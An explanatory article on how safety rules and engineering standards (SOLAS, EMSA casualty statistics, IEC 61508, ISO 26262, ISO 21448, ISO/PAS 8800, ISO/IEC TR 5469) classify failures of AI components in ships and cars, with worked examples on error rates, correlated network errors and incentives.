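# Sources of failure in AI-enabled safety-critical systems and how safety rules classify them

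## How safety rules explained accidents before AI

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or badly damage property or the environment. Ships, cars, aircraft and many medical devices are examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the work in all these fields, such as marking suspicious spots on scans, keeping cars in their lanes and recommending course changes to ships' officers. Most of the safety rules for these fields are older than the AI. They were written mainly with two causes of accidents in mind, equipment that breaks and people who make mistakes, and much of the safety system, including inspections, licences and accident forms, still follows that division.

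Some accidents involving AI are hard to classify. Suppose a cargo ship is crossing a busy strait at night. Its collision-avoidance software recommends a turn to port, the officer of the watch makes the turn, and the ship hits a fishing boat. Investigators later find that the radar and computer were in working order and that the program ran as its developers intended. The officer followed the company's procedure, which was to follow the software's recommendation unless there was a clear reason not to. The accident form has a box for equipment failure and a box for human action, and it is not obvious which applies.

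### Faults, failures and errors

Engineers give narrow meanings to the words "hazard", "fault" and "failure". A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not it does, such as a loaded tanker in a narrow channel with no means of steering. A fault is something wrong inside a part or a program, such as a corroded relay in the steering gear, and it may have no effect for months. A failure is the event in which a part or system stops doing its job, as when the helmsman turns the wheel and the rudder does not move.

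What engineers can do about a failure depends on its origin. In a random hardware failure, a physical part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time, but engineers can measure how often this happens. They usually protect against such failures by adding a spare. If a ship has two steering pumps, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on a given voyage, both will break down on about one voyage in a million.

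A systematic failure has a definite cause in design, specification or procedure, and it recurs whenever the same conditions occur. If a car's braking software misreads a sensor below minus twenty degrees, it will do so in every car of that model whenever it is that cold. A second computer running the same software would not help, because it would make the same error. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several safeguards that looked independent.

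Human error is an action or omission that departs from what the person meant to do or from what the task required, as when a driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake. The line between human error and systematic failure depends partly on how failures are classified, since someone's mistake also caused the fault in that braking software. In ordinary speech, "human error" means a mistake by the driver or by the crew on a ship's bridge, but accident statistics can also include mistakes by other people.

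The software in the strait brings a further complication if it contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. A programmer writing rules might specify that an alarm sounds whenever another ship will pass within half a nautical mile in the next twelve minutes. Anyone can read that rule, dispute it and test both sides of the limit. For a learned component, developers instead collect examples, perhaps recordings of thousands of encounters between ships and the manoeuvres that good officers chose. A training program then adjusts a large set of numbers until the component's outputs match the examples closely enough. Those numbers make up the finished component, and usually no single one represents "fishing boat" or "pass astern". Developers can't look up how the component will handle an encounter unlike any in the examples, so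 they have to run it to find out.

"AI" is a looser term than this. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy and generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition is broad enough to include much software with hand-written rules, for which the older categories work fairly well.

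Bad advice from a learned component is clearly no random hardware failure, because no part wore out. It looks more like a systematic failure, since the same encounter will tend to produce the same bad advice on every ship that carries the software. But there may be no line of code and no sentence in the specification that an engineer could point to as the mistake. (Engineering standards now have a separate term, functional insufficiency, for a system that is unsafe in some situations although nothing in it has broken.)

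### SOLAS and Boison's four failure sources

A safety convention is a treaty in which states agree on minimum standards and commit to enforcing them. The best-known one for ships is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). States adopted the first version in 1914, two years after the *Titanic* sank, and the current version in 1974.

SOLAS specifies what equipment a ship must carry, such as radar, lifeboats and fire detectors, and how that equipment must perform. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, arranges surveys to check that the ship complies. It often delegates this work to classification societies, which are private bodies of technical inspectors. A ship that passes gets the certificates it needs to trade internationally. Port states, the countries where the ship calls, can inspect it again and detain it if they find serious deficiencies.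 A companion convention, STCW, sets standards of training, certification and watchkeeping for the crew. The master has the authority to make any decision that safety requires and is responsible for the result.

The surveys look for bad equipment, and the crew certificates keep out unqualified people. David King Boison, a maritime and port consultant, builds on this point in the Ghana Shippers' Authority's *Solas at the Algorithmic Frontier* (2026), the lead article in the January to March issue of the authority's journal, *Shipping Review*. SOLAS, he argues, took shape when investigators could trace safety failures to physical deficiencies or human actions. Under the convention, instruments inform and people decide. With AI, he writes, failures may also arise from misaligned incentives, opaque algorithms, insufficient training or unclear authority. He lists the four in a single sentence without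 defining them, but his examples elsewhere in the article make the meaning fairly plain:

- Misaligned incentives reward people, or an automated system, for something other than safety. A master may follow the recommendations of a port's traffic software against his own judgement because refusal could bring delay and commercial penalties.
- Opaque algorithms produce outputs whose reasons neither users nor investigators can reconstruct. An officer who doubts a recommendation then has no reasoning to check, and an investigator cannot tell why the software made it.
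- Insufficient training leaves people unprepared to supervise a system, or to take over when it stops working. A learned component can also lack training in its own sense, when its data contain nothing like the situation at hand.
- Unclear authority exists where several people or systems influence a decision and nobody has settled whose judgement prevails. If a port's software sets the order of arrivals and a master complies, it may be hard to say whether the port advised the ship or in effect directed it.

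Two of the four also appear in the wider literature. Drawing on 333 sources about AI in infrastructure, workplaces and the environment, Coldicutt and colleagues found that pressure to deploy untested technology quickly can displace governance and assurance. They also call the opacity of AI supply chains a structural barrier to safety, which means the problem includes the data, labour and suppliers behind the algorithm as well as the algorithm itself.

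All four problems existed before AI. Shipping companies rewarded punctuality, which gave captains a reason to keep up speed in fog. Suppliers sold ordinary software without showing customers how it worked. Crews went to sea with equipment they only partly understood. Ships carrying a local pilot have long had two people with authority on the bridge, a complication that Boison mentions.

His history is also too simple. The *Titanic* carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board, which was enough to satisfy the British rules of the day. Part of the problem in the disaster that led to SOLAS was therefore an inadequate rule, which is neither a broken part nor a mistake by anyone on the ship. Since 1998 SOLAS has also covered company management ashore by requiring shipping companies to run a safety management system, with documented procedures for finding and controlling risks, assigning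 responsibility and learning from incidents.

Boison is on firmer ground when he turns to inspection. A port inspector can confirm that the required equipment is on board and works. Port inspections are not set up to examine how an officer and an algorithm arrive at a decision together, or whether the officer could realistically have refused the algorithm's advice. A ship could pass every survey and still have all four problems. (For autonomous ships the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency responsible for SOLAS, has drawn up a separate code, which grew out of a review of how existing treaties apply to ships with varying degrees of autonomy.)

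### What the human-error figure counts

People who want more AI on ships often cite the share of accidents that involve human error. Boison writes that, according to the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), human error is a contributing factor in roughly 67 to 75 percent of the marine casualties investigated in recent years. He calls this figure a central justification for decision-support software, which does not get tired or distracted. He does not say which edition of EMSA's statistics the figure comes from.

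The range does not match the main shares in EMSA's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025), which covers 2015 to 2024. A newer edition, *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2026* (2026), came out in October 2026. Figures change slightly between editions because states keep updating old cases. The mismatch matters less than what EMSA counts.

EMSA's database has three layers. At the top is the casualty event, such as a collision, a grounding or a fire. Behind it lie one or more accident events, which are things that went wrong on the way there, and investigators assign each of them to one of five types: human action, system or equipment failure, other agent or vessel, hazardous material, or unknown. Behind each accident event lie contributing factors, conditions that helped to bring it about or made it worse. Investigators can choose from 185 of these.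 The overview then gives several different "human" shares:

| Share | Share of what | What counts as human |
|---|---|---|
| 57.7% | accident events | events of the type "human action" |
| 64.5% | contributing factors | factors behind a human-action event |
| 50.5% | contributing factors | factors in the category "human behaviour" |
| 78.8% | contributing factors | factors behind a human-action event, plus all other factors in the category "human behaviour" |

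None of these figures is a share of casualties, and the difference can be large. If one collision follows a human action and an equipment failure, and another follows a human action and two equipment failures, human actions make up two of the five accident events, or 40 percent, but appear in 100 percent of the accidents. EMSA also calculates the share of investigated casualties with at least one human action, the measure closest to Boison's wording, and reports that human action ranks first by that measure too.

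The overview is inconsistent about what the two percentages measure. Its executive summary describes the 64.5 percent as a share of accident events and the 78.8 percent as a share of investigated casualties, whereas the detailed chapter gives both as shares of contributing factors. The chapter is the better source because it explains how EMSA arrives at the 78.8 percent. Someone who read only the summary would reach a conclusion much like Boison's.

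EMSA's category "human behaviour" includes teamwork on the bridge, maintenance and manning, as well as two factors from management ashore, design and system acquisition. A naval architect's poor layout or a purchasing department's poor choice of software therefore counts as human behaviour, as does a lookout falling asleep. Equipment failures also add to the human share. They account for 21.0 percent of all contributing factors, and 55.7 percent of those factors are human behaviour. This adds nearly 12 points to the 64.5 percent and explains most of the rise to 78.8 percent.

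This weakens the usual argument for automation somewhat. Software that never tires might remove much of the human share if that share consisted only of mistakes by tired and distracted officers, but to the extent that it consists of decisions about design and purchasing, new software brings more such decisions. It is hard to say how much of the share comes from each, and EMSA cautions that human behaviour leads the list "in number and not necessarily in contribution".

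The same list of factors supports the point that Boison's four sources are older than AI on ships. It includes business climate, design, regulatory activities, and the organisation and general management of the company. Training appears in the remedies, where about one in ten of the 2,426 safety recommendations and actions that states reported for 2015 to 2024 concerned training, skills and experience. Opacity is the exception, as the 185 factors are sorted into 21 groups and it has no heading of its own.

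MarineLink's *By the Numbers* (2026) reports that the insurer Allianz Commercial recorded 2,818 shipping incidents worldwide in 2025 and classed 1,505 of them, or 53 percent, as machinery damage or failure. This does not conflict with EMSA's figures on the human share, because Allianz sorts incidents by what happened, while EMSA's figures concern why they happened. For example, an engine that stops because the company put off its maintenance is a machinery failure in Allianz's count and could be human behaviour in EMSA's.

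Under EMSA's scheme, the collision in the strait would probably be classified as a human action. An accident event need only be inappropriate and significant in the sequence that led to the casualty, and the turn to port was both. The definition makes no exception for an officer who followed procedure. Investigators could record the software's design, or the company's decision to buy it, as a contributing factor. They might even interpret "system or equipment failure" broadly enough to include software that ran as its developers intended. But EMSA categorises design and system acquisition as human behaviour, so those factors would still count towards the 78.8 percent, whichever type of event the investigators chose.

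## When nothing is broken: how engineering standards classify errors of learned components

An engineer assessing the collision-avoidance software from the strait would start with its advice to turn to port, not with the officer's action, and would need a category for bad output from sound equipment. The most detailed categories of this kind come from standards for road vehicles. (The new code for autonomous ships has its own list of hazards.)

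### Malfunctions: IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electronic and software-based systems that perform safety functions, such as the circuit that stops a factory press when someone opens its guard. Individual industries adapt it. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the adaptation for road vehicles. Both standards cover malfunctions, in which part of a system stops doing its job.

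Both standards divide malfunctions into random hardware failures and systematic failures. Under IEC 61508's definition, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate a systematic failure. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, traces the division to the history of the field. Engineers worried mainly about random failures when safety functions consisted only of hardware, and systematic failures became the larger concern as the use of software grew.

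The standards set numerical limits on random hardware failures. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares with the levels used in other industries. SIL 1 allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 100,000 hours. SIL 4, the strictest, allows 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million hours. The automotive levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, and ASIL D has the same limit as SIL 4.

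Software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate, so the standards prescribe how it should be developed. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that Part 6 of the standard lists development methods and marks each as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the ASIL. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) notes that the guidelines for airborne software similarly rely on a rigorous process for finding development errors and intentionally avoid failure probabilities.

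Engineers choose the ASIL by estimating how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how easily the driver could control the car if it happened. If all three estimates are at their worst, the result is ASIL D. Many milder combinations get no ASIL and are labeled "quality management" (QM), which means the company's ordinary quality control is enough.

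### Functional insufficiencies: ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

A camera that cannot see through thick fog has not malfunctioned, since it is performing as well as any camera of its type. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Its central term is functional insufficiency, which can be a gap in the specification, such as not defining what the car should do at a traffic light that has lost power, or a limit of performance, as with the camera in fog. An insufficiency may have no effect for years until the car meets a triggering condition, such as the fog. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers.

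A component can pass the ISO 26262 analysis and still be dangerous in this second sense. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, give an example from the chip company Qualcomm, where they work. A car offers hands-off driving on certain motorways, and a learned component decides whether the road ahead qualifies. Under ISO 26262 the engineers rated unintended activation as QM, on the ground that the driver remains responsible for the car. In their SOTIF analysis, however, the component could wrongly approve a road, and the driver would then let go of the wheel when the car still needed steering. The analysis rated the possible injuries as severe and the situation as only normally controllable. By the paper's own ASIL table, that combination earns a QM rating only if the situation is rare. (The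 engineers assumed, for the sake of the example, that the remaining risk was too high, so the case shows how a hazard can slip past one standard but not how large it is.)

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska et al., 2026) examines which standards cover five limitations of deep neural networks: poor generalisation to new situations, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. ISO 26262 covers none of them, while ISO 21448 covers several, including poor generalisation.

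ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), combines the two standards for AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Malfunctions of an AI system come under adapted clauses of ISO 26262, and functional insufficiencies come under an extended version of ISO 21448. The specification also adds a causal model for tracing an insufficiency back to its sources. ISO acknowledges in the introduction that AI varies too much for detailed universal requirements, so each manufacturer has to build a safety argument for its own project.

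ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, used a similar case, the battery of an electric car, to show which document covers which part of a system. A learned model estimates the battery's remaining charge, and a serious error could lead to overcharging and a fire. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the model, while ISO 26262 still covers the conventional parts around it, including a simple monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can block the model's output. Engineers can assign most of the safety requirements to the monitor, which they know how to verify. But if the model can fail in a way the monitor cannot catch, the model has to meet some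 of the safety requirements itself.

### Sorting five perception errors

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) classify faults in a car's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) as hardware, environmental, calibration, software or synergistic. They match hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262, and environmental faults to ISO 21448. Fog is not strictly a fault as ISO 26262 defines the term, but they say they use the word broadly. The taxonomy ends where the sensor passes its data to the AI, so it does not cover errors of the learned component itself.

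| Error | Category in the taxonomy | Usual classification | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| A camera's sensor dies | hardware | random hardware failure | ISO 26262 |
| The camera's firmware crashes | software | systematic failure | ISO 26262 |
| Fog hides a pedestrian | environmental | performance limit with a triggering condition | ISO 21448 |
| The network fails to recognise an overturned lorry | none | functional insufficiency of the learned component | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 |
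| Annotators mislabelled the training data | none | development error that leads to a functional insufficiency | ISO/PAS 8800 |

An error's classification can depend on the details. If one camera fails from age, that is a random hardware failure, but if a whole batch fails because a badly designed seal lets in moisture, the failure is systematic. A firmware crash usually comes from a programming mistake, but radiation can cause the same symptom by flipping a bit in memory, in which case the cause is random. One awkward case in the taxonomy is camera pixels burnt out by another vehicle's lidar laser. Possenti and colleagues count the burnt pixels as a hardware fault even though the cause is external, whereas they count momentary glare as environmental.

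The same accident can be classified in three ways, depending on its cause. Suppose a car's automated driving function should switch off in thick fog, but it stays on and the car hits someone. If a programming error disabled the fog detector, the failure is systematic. If the detector worked but could not tell thick fog from thin, the car had a performance limit. If nobody had written a requirement about fog, the specification was insufficient.

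Some accidents happen only when two causes covered by different standards combine. A lidar whose laser is losing power may detect objects far enough away on a clear night but not in light mist. ISO 26262 covers the weak laser and ISO 21448 covers the mist, so an engineer who studied only one of these causes might conclude that the car was safe. Possenti and colleagues classify such combinations as synergistic.

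Mislabelled training data is the hardest of the five to classify. If annotators labelled people on electric scooters as vehicles, the resulting error has an identifiable cause and can be removed only by correcting the data and retraining the network. That fits the definition of a systematic failure fairly well. But the network has correctly learned the labels it was given, and on the road the problem appears as poor performance on one kind of input, which is a functional insufficiency. ISO/PAS 8800 allows both descriptions, because it includes a safety analysis of the datasets and a causal model that links causes to insufficiencies. The overturned lorry is a related case, but there the training data probably lacked relevant examples rather than containing wrong labels.

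Each kind of problem needs a different remedy. A second camera helps if the first one fails, but fog impairs both. Handling fog requires another kind of sensor or a narrower operational design domain (the conditions in which the function is designed to work safely), while the problem with scooter riders requires new labels. Whether the car was legally defective is a separate question.

### How much depends on the AI: ISO/IEC TR 5469

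The automotive documents classify errors, whereas TR 5469 classifies uses of AI in any industry. It is a technical report, so it gives information and recommendations but no binding requirements. ISO and IEC wrote it because mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some forbade its use.

The report sorts a use of AI in two ways. One is the usage level, which describes how far the safety function depends on the AI:

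- **A1:** the AI is in the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically.
- **A2:** the AI is in the system but cannot make decisions automatically, as when it only runs diagnostics.
- **B1 and B2:** developers use the AI only while building the system, with automated decisions possible at B1 and not at B2.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
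- **D:** the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two well enough.

The other is the technology class. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough to develop and review the AI. In Class II they are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap. In Class III, nobody yet knows of methods that would reduce the risk enough. One component can contain parts from several classes. The ordinary program libraries that run a neural network are Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

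The report's recommendation depends on both level and class. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class. At every other level, existing standards can be applied to Class I, Class II needs additional requirements suited to the level, and Class III has no known solution. The report also allows an AI to keep learning in service only at level D.

Developers thus have a strong incentive to claim level D, and it isn't always clear that a system qualifies. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system for ships that take on hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks, the system predicts how the gas will spread and shows operators a map. A conventional emergency shutdown, independent of the AI, stops the fuelling when the concentration gets too high. The paper classifies the AI as level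 D because of this independence, but the AI's warnings are also meant to let operators act early and so avoid emergency shutdowns. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the number of times a safety system has to act. Level C therefore seems the better fit, and it would bring extra requirements and rule out learning in service.

ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part successor to TR 5469, called TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements to be used alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN. The British entry, BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will give examples, and the comment period for a committee draft of it ended on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and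 AI systems*. Flehmig and colleagues, writing later that year, still describe TS 22440 as under development, so TR 5469 remains the reference for now.

### From misses per object to failures per hour

Developers of a learned component usually measure its error rate per object or per image, but the limits in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are mostly rates per hour. Comparing the two requires some arithmetic and several assumptions.

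Suppose, for illustration, that a car in a city passes 100 pedestrians an hour and its network misses one in 10,000. The network then misses 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 pedestrians per hour, or one every 100 hours. The ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour is a million times lower.

This comparison is too harsh, since most pedestrians are on the pavement and the car would pass them safely. Suppose only one pedestrian in 10,000 would be hit if the car did not brake. Dangerous misses then occur at 0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, still 100 times the limit. The network would meet the limit only if it missed no more than one pedestrian in a million. Even this figure assumes that the network misses people in danger no more often than other pedestrians, which is doubtful, because a child who runs out between parked cars is harder to see than an adult waiting at a crossing.

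*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes a similar calculation in reverse. It starts from the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and uses the number of requests per hour to find the error probability allowed per request.

A network that misses a pedestrian in one image is more likely to miss them in the next, because both images show the same person in the same coat and the same light, a fraction of a second apart. A developer therefore can't treat each image as an independent chance to detect the pedestrian. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of images, and the car takes ten images before it has to brake. If the images were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten would be 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. Because they are not, the chance is higher.

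Now suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 is wearing something that the network never recognises, and that for everyone else the misses are independent. The network still misses pedestrians in about 10 percent of images, so a test on single images would hardly reveal the difference. But the chance that it misses a pedestrian in all ten images is now about one in 1,000, which is ten million times the first estimate, and taking more images would not reduce it noticeably.

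Pai works through a real design problem of this kind for NASA. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for "no entry" signs, and a network examines 12 images of each one. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six images, so it misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. The system must miss a sign in fewer than two of every 10,000 taxi operations. If misses in different images were independent, their number would follow a binomial distribution, and the network could miss the sign in up to 12.4 percent of images and still meet this target. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent to leave a margin.

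At 10 percent, the formula gives about one missed sign in 20,000, well within the target. But if one sign in 1,000 were so badly lit that the network missed it every time, the system would fail at least five times as often as the target allows, even though the network could still meet the 10 percent requirement.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He says engineers may use the formula to set the requirement but not to verify it, and that testers must check the finished system on realistic sequences of images. This is reasonable as long as they also test the target for whole signs, because the figure of 10 percent per image guarantees little by itself.

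### When two models make the same mistake

A developer might hope that two neural networks detecting pedestrians will back each other up as well as the two independent steering pumps do in the earlier example.

The chance that both networks err depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Let p be the chance that each network misses a given pedestrian, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the networks always miss the same people. By the definition of correlation for yes-or-no events,

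ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

where P(both miss) is the chance that both networks miss the pedestrian. Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0, the second term is zero and the result is 0.000001, as for the pumps. With ρ = 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.0005, and the first is negligible. The second network then only halves the misses, while the developer who assumed independence expected a thousandfold reduction. Even with ρ = 0.01, joint misses are about 11 times as common as they would be if the networks' errors were independent.

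Shared errors of this kind are common-cause failures, and learned components have many possible common causes. Two networks may have been trained on the same photographs with the same wrong labels, and both may depend on cameras that work poorly in the dark. ISO/IEC therefore recommend combining redundancy with diversity. Developers can use different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware, sensors or types of AI. Different sensors help only if their weaknesses also differ. For example, fog degrades both cameras and lidar, as Possenti and colleagues point out, but it affects radar much less.

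It is hard to predict how much diversity any of these measures will produce. ISO/IEC treat it as an open question whether existing diversity metrics are suitable for choosing which networks to combine. A manufacturer that relies on redundant networks has to provide evidence from testing and simulation that they don't fail together. This means estimating ρ in the formula, which takes a great many test cases when errors are as rare as one in 1,000.

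### Are learned errors systematic or random?

Engineers disagree about whether a failure rate should be used to describe a learned component. Once training ends, a network normally gives the same output for identical inputs. This suggests that its errors are systematic, and IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 set no hourly limit for systematic failures. But nobody can predict which inputs the network will receive next, so its errors look random to a passenger.

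In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues for the systematic view. She objects to measuring AI with techniques developed for random hardware failures, arguing that they do not uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures. Part of her argument is that machine learning models behave non-deterministically. This is not true of a fixed network of the kind Pai describes, and her case is stronger without that claim. If a network misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the errors may be scattered over all sorts of people or fall almost entirely on wheelchair users. The rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the design has a specific flaw that developers could find and correct.

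Jens Braband of Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that many machine learning models are statistical models, so their errors should count toward the rate of dangerous random failures that the relevant SIL allows. If the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the network accounts for half of it, the hardware can account for at most the other half.

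The best argument for this approach is that the alternative often amounts to counting the errors as zero. With ordinary software, engineers try to remove every fault and then leave the software out of the failure calculation. Nobody expects a network that recognises pedestrians to be free of errors, so leaving the network out would make the system look safer than it is.

Pai states this position mathematically, defining the probability of failure as the total probability of all the inputs on which the network is wrong. If a network fails on every pedestrian carrying an umbrella and on no others, and these make up 2 percent of the pedestrians in its inputs, its failure probability is 2 percent, even though its response to each of them is fixed. The only randomness is in which pedestrians cross the road. Under this definition, an error can be systematic and still have a probability. Pai describes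 the network errors he analyzes as insufficient performance and distinguishes them from random hardware failures.

This seems to show that a failure rate can be meaningful, but the figure of 2 percent holds only for a certain mix of pedestrians. In a rainy week, when more people carry umbrellas, the same network in the same car might fail ten times as often, whereas a relay's failure rate does not depend on the mix of pedestrians. ISO/IEC likewise accept statistical evaluation for trained AI, on the assumption that the test data are sufficiently similar to what the system will meet in service.

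The two views lead to different kinds of testing. On the systematic view, testers vary clothing, posture, light and weather to find the cause of each miss, and developers then correct it. How often umbrellas appear in real traffic matters little for this work. It is hard to know when to stop, because testers who find nothing new may have looked in the wrong places. Retraining can also introduce new errors while it removes old ones, so testers have to repeat much of the work.

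On the statistical view, testers need a sample that resembles real use, and they have to count independent encounters, so twelve images of the same sign count as one. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system misses fewer than two signs in 10,000, they would have to test it on about 15,000 separate signs without a miss. Showing that it has fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour would take about 300 million hours of driving without one. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need more than three years to do this, and if the network were updated in the meantime, the earlier hours might no longer count as evidence.

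The records also have to be detailed enough to distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined logs that record a component's errors without making this distinction. They found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. They also describe the assumption that successive decisions are independent as "only approximate, at best". False alarms are hard to count anyway. If a car brakes and nobody gets hurt, the log does not show whether it needed to brake, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

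A sensible programme would use both methods, first searching deliberately for flaws and then statistically testing whatever remains. Mixing the two requires care. ISO/IEC suggest including rare but very harmful events in the test data more often than they occur in reality. This is a good way to find flaws, but the share of errors in such a test no longer estimates the share on the road unless analysts correct for the extra cases.

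Since any measured rate depends on the mix of inputs, some designers also have the car check whether its surroundings still resemble the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) compares a traffic-sign recognition system with and without such a check. Without the check, the system's response depended only on the network's output and conditions such as speed. Adding it let the system also consider whether the recognition was trustworthy and move to its most cautious state when there was reason for doubt. In one case, a false alarm made the system unnecessarily cautious but did not disrupt the drive.

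## Misaligned incentives in companies and in system objectives

Most remedies for the errors of learned components take money or time. Another kind of sensor raises the price of every car, and testing a system on 15,000 separate signs delays its launch. How much of this a company does depends partly on who bears the loss if it does too little. "Misaligned incentives" usually means that a company gains from a thinner safety margin while other people bear much of the loss. AI engineers also use the phrase for a system optimised for a measure that omits part of what safety requires. The two problems need different remedies, so this section calls the first "shifted costs" and the second "incomplete objectives".

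### Shifted costs

Suppose a shipping company can save $5,000 on each port call by accepting a thinner safety margin, for example by booking one tug instead of two. (All figures are invented.) This adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that costs $100 million. The expected loss is 0.0001 × $100 million = $10,000 per call, twice the saving, so a company that bore all of it would book the second tug. But suppose the company bears only 10 percent of the loss, and insurers, cargo owners, injured people and coastal towns bear the rest. The company's expected loss is then $1,000, so it gains $4,000 per call on average, even though society as a whole loses $5,000.

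With these figures, the company has a financial reason to book the second tug only if it bears more than half of the loss. A fine could have the same effect, but it would have to exceed $40 million per accident, on top of the $10 million the company already bears.

Experience is unlikely to change the company's decision. If its ships make 200 port calls a year, the thinner margin saves $1 million a year and causes one extra accident every 50 years on average. The company has about an 82 percent chance of going ten years without such an accident. By then the managers can point to $10 million in savings and a clean record, and they may honestly believe that the second tug was never necessary. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, describes a similar process at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.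 The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation comes to accept a degraded state as normal because nothing visibly bad has happened yet.

Their example of hazardous incentives is the Boeing 737 MAX. They write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. The MAX version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. Two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. The case doesn't fully match the tug example, because the grounding cost Boeing billions of dollars, probably far more than the missing safety work would have. The company seems to have misjudged the risk as well as passing part of it to others.

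The burden of a failure can also shift from a software vendor to its customers. Boison points out in the Ghana Shippers' Authority journal that ships' masters remain exposed to legal and professional consequences when AI contributes to an accident, while designers and vendors often face little accountability. A vendor in that position has less reason to pay for a last round of testing.

### Incomplete objectives

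Suppose a port uses software to decide how far apart ships enter a narrow channel, and the developers score it on the number of ships it handles per day. (These figures are invented too.) A gap of 15 minutes allows 96 ships a day, and a gap of 10 minutes allows 144, so the software chooses 10 minutes. If a ship then loses engine power in the channel, the ship behind has 10 minutes to stop instead of 15. Even if the port bears the entire cost of a collision, the software will still choose the shorter gap, because its score does not include that cost.

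One repair is to subtract w points for every close call. Suppose there are 0.5 close calls a day with the longer gap and 4.5 with the shorter one. The scores are then 96 − 0.5w and 144 − 4.5w, which are equal when w = 12. The software still chooses the shorter gap if w is below 12, and switches to the longer one if w is above 12. Someone therefore has to decide how many extra ships are worth one close call. If that person earns a bonus for throughput, shifted costs can influence the choice of w.

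Even a well-chosen weight applies only to the close calls that the port counts. If the port counts only ships that pass too near each other, the score omits near-groundings. The port could instead set a minimum gap between ships that the software may not reduce, no matter how many more ships could then pass, but someone would have to choose a minimum that also works in fog.

In ISO 21448's terms, an incomplete objective is a gap in the specification, and it can cause an accident even when nothing breaks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI in general. Each AI in a system may operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards. The paper recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of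 the system, and then look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. In the port, they would probably identify "admit the next ship" as unsafe whenever a ship is stuck in the channel, however well that command scores. The paper is conceptual, and its worked example is an intelligence agency that monitors chats, so it does not show how well the method would work in a port.

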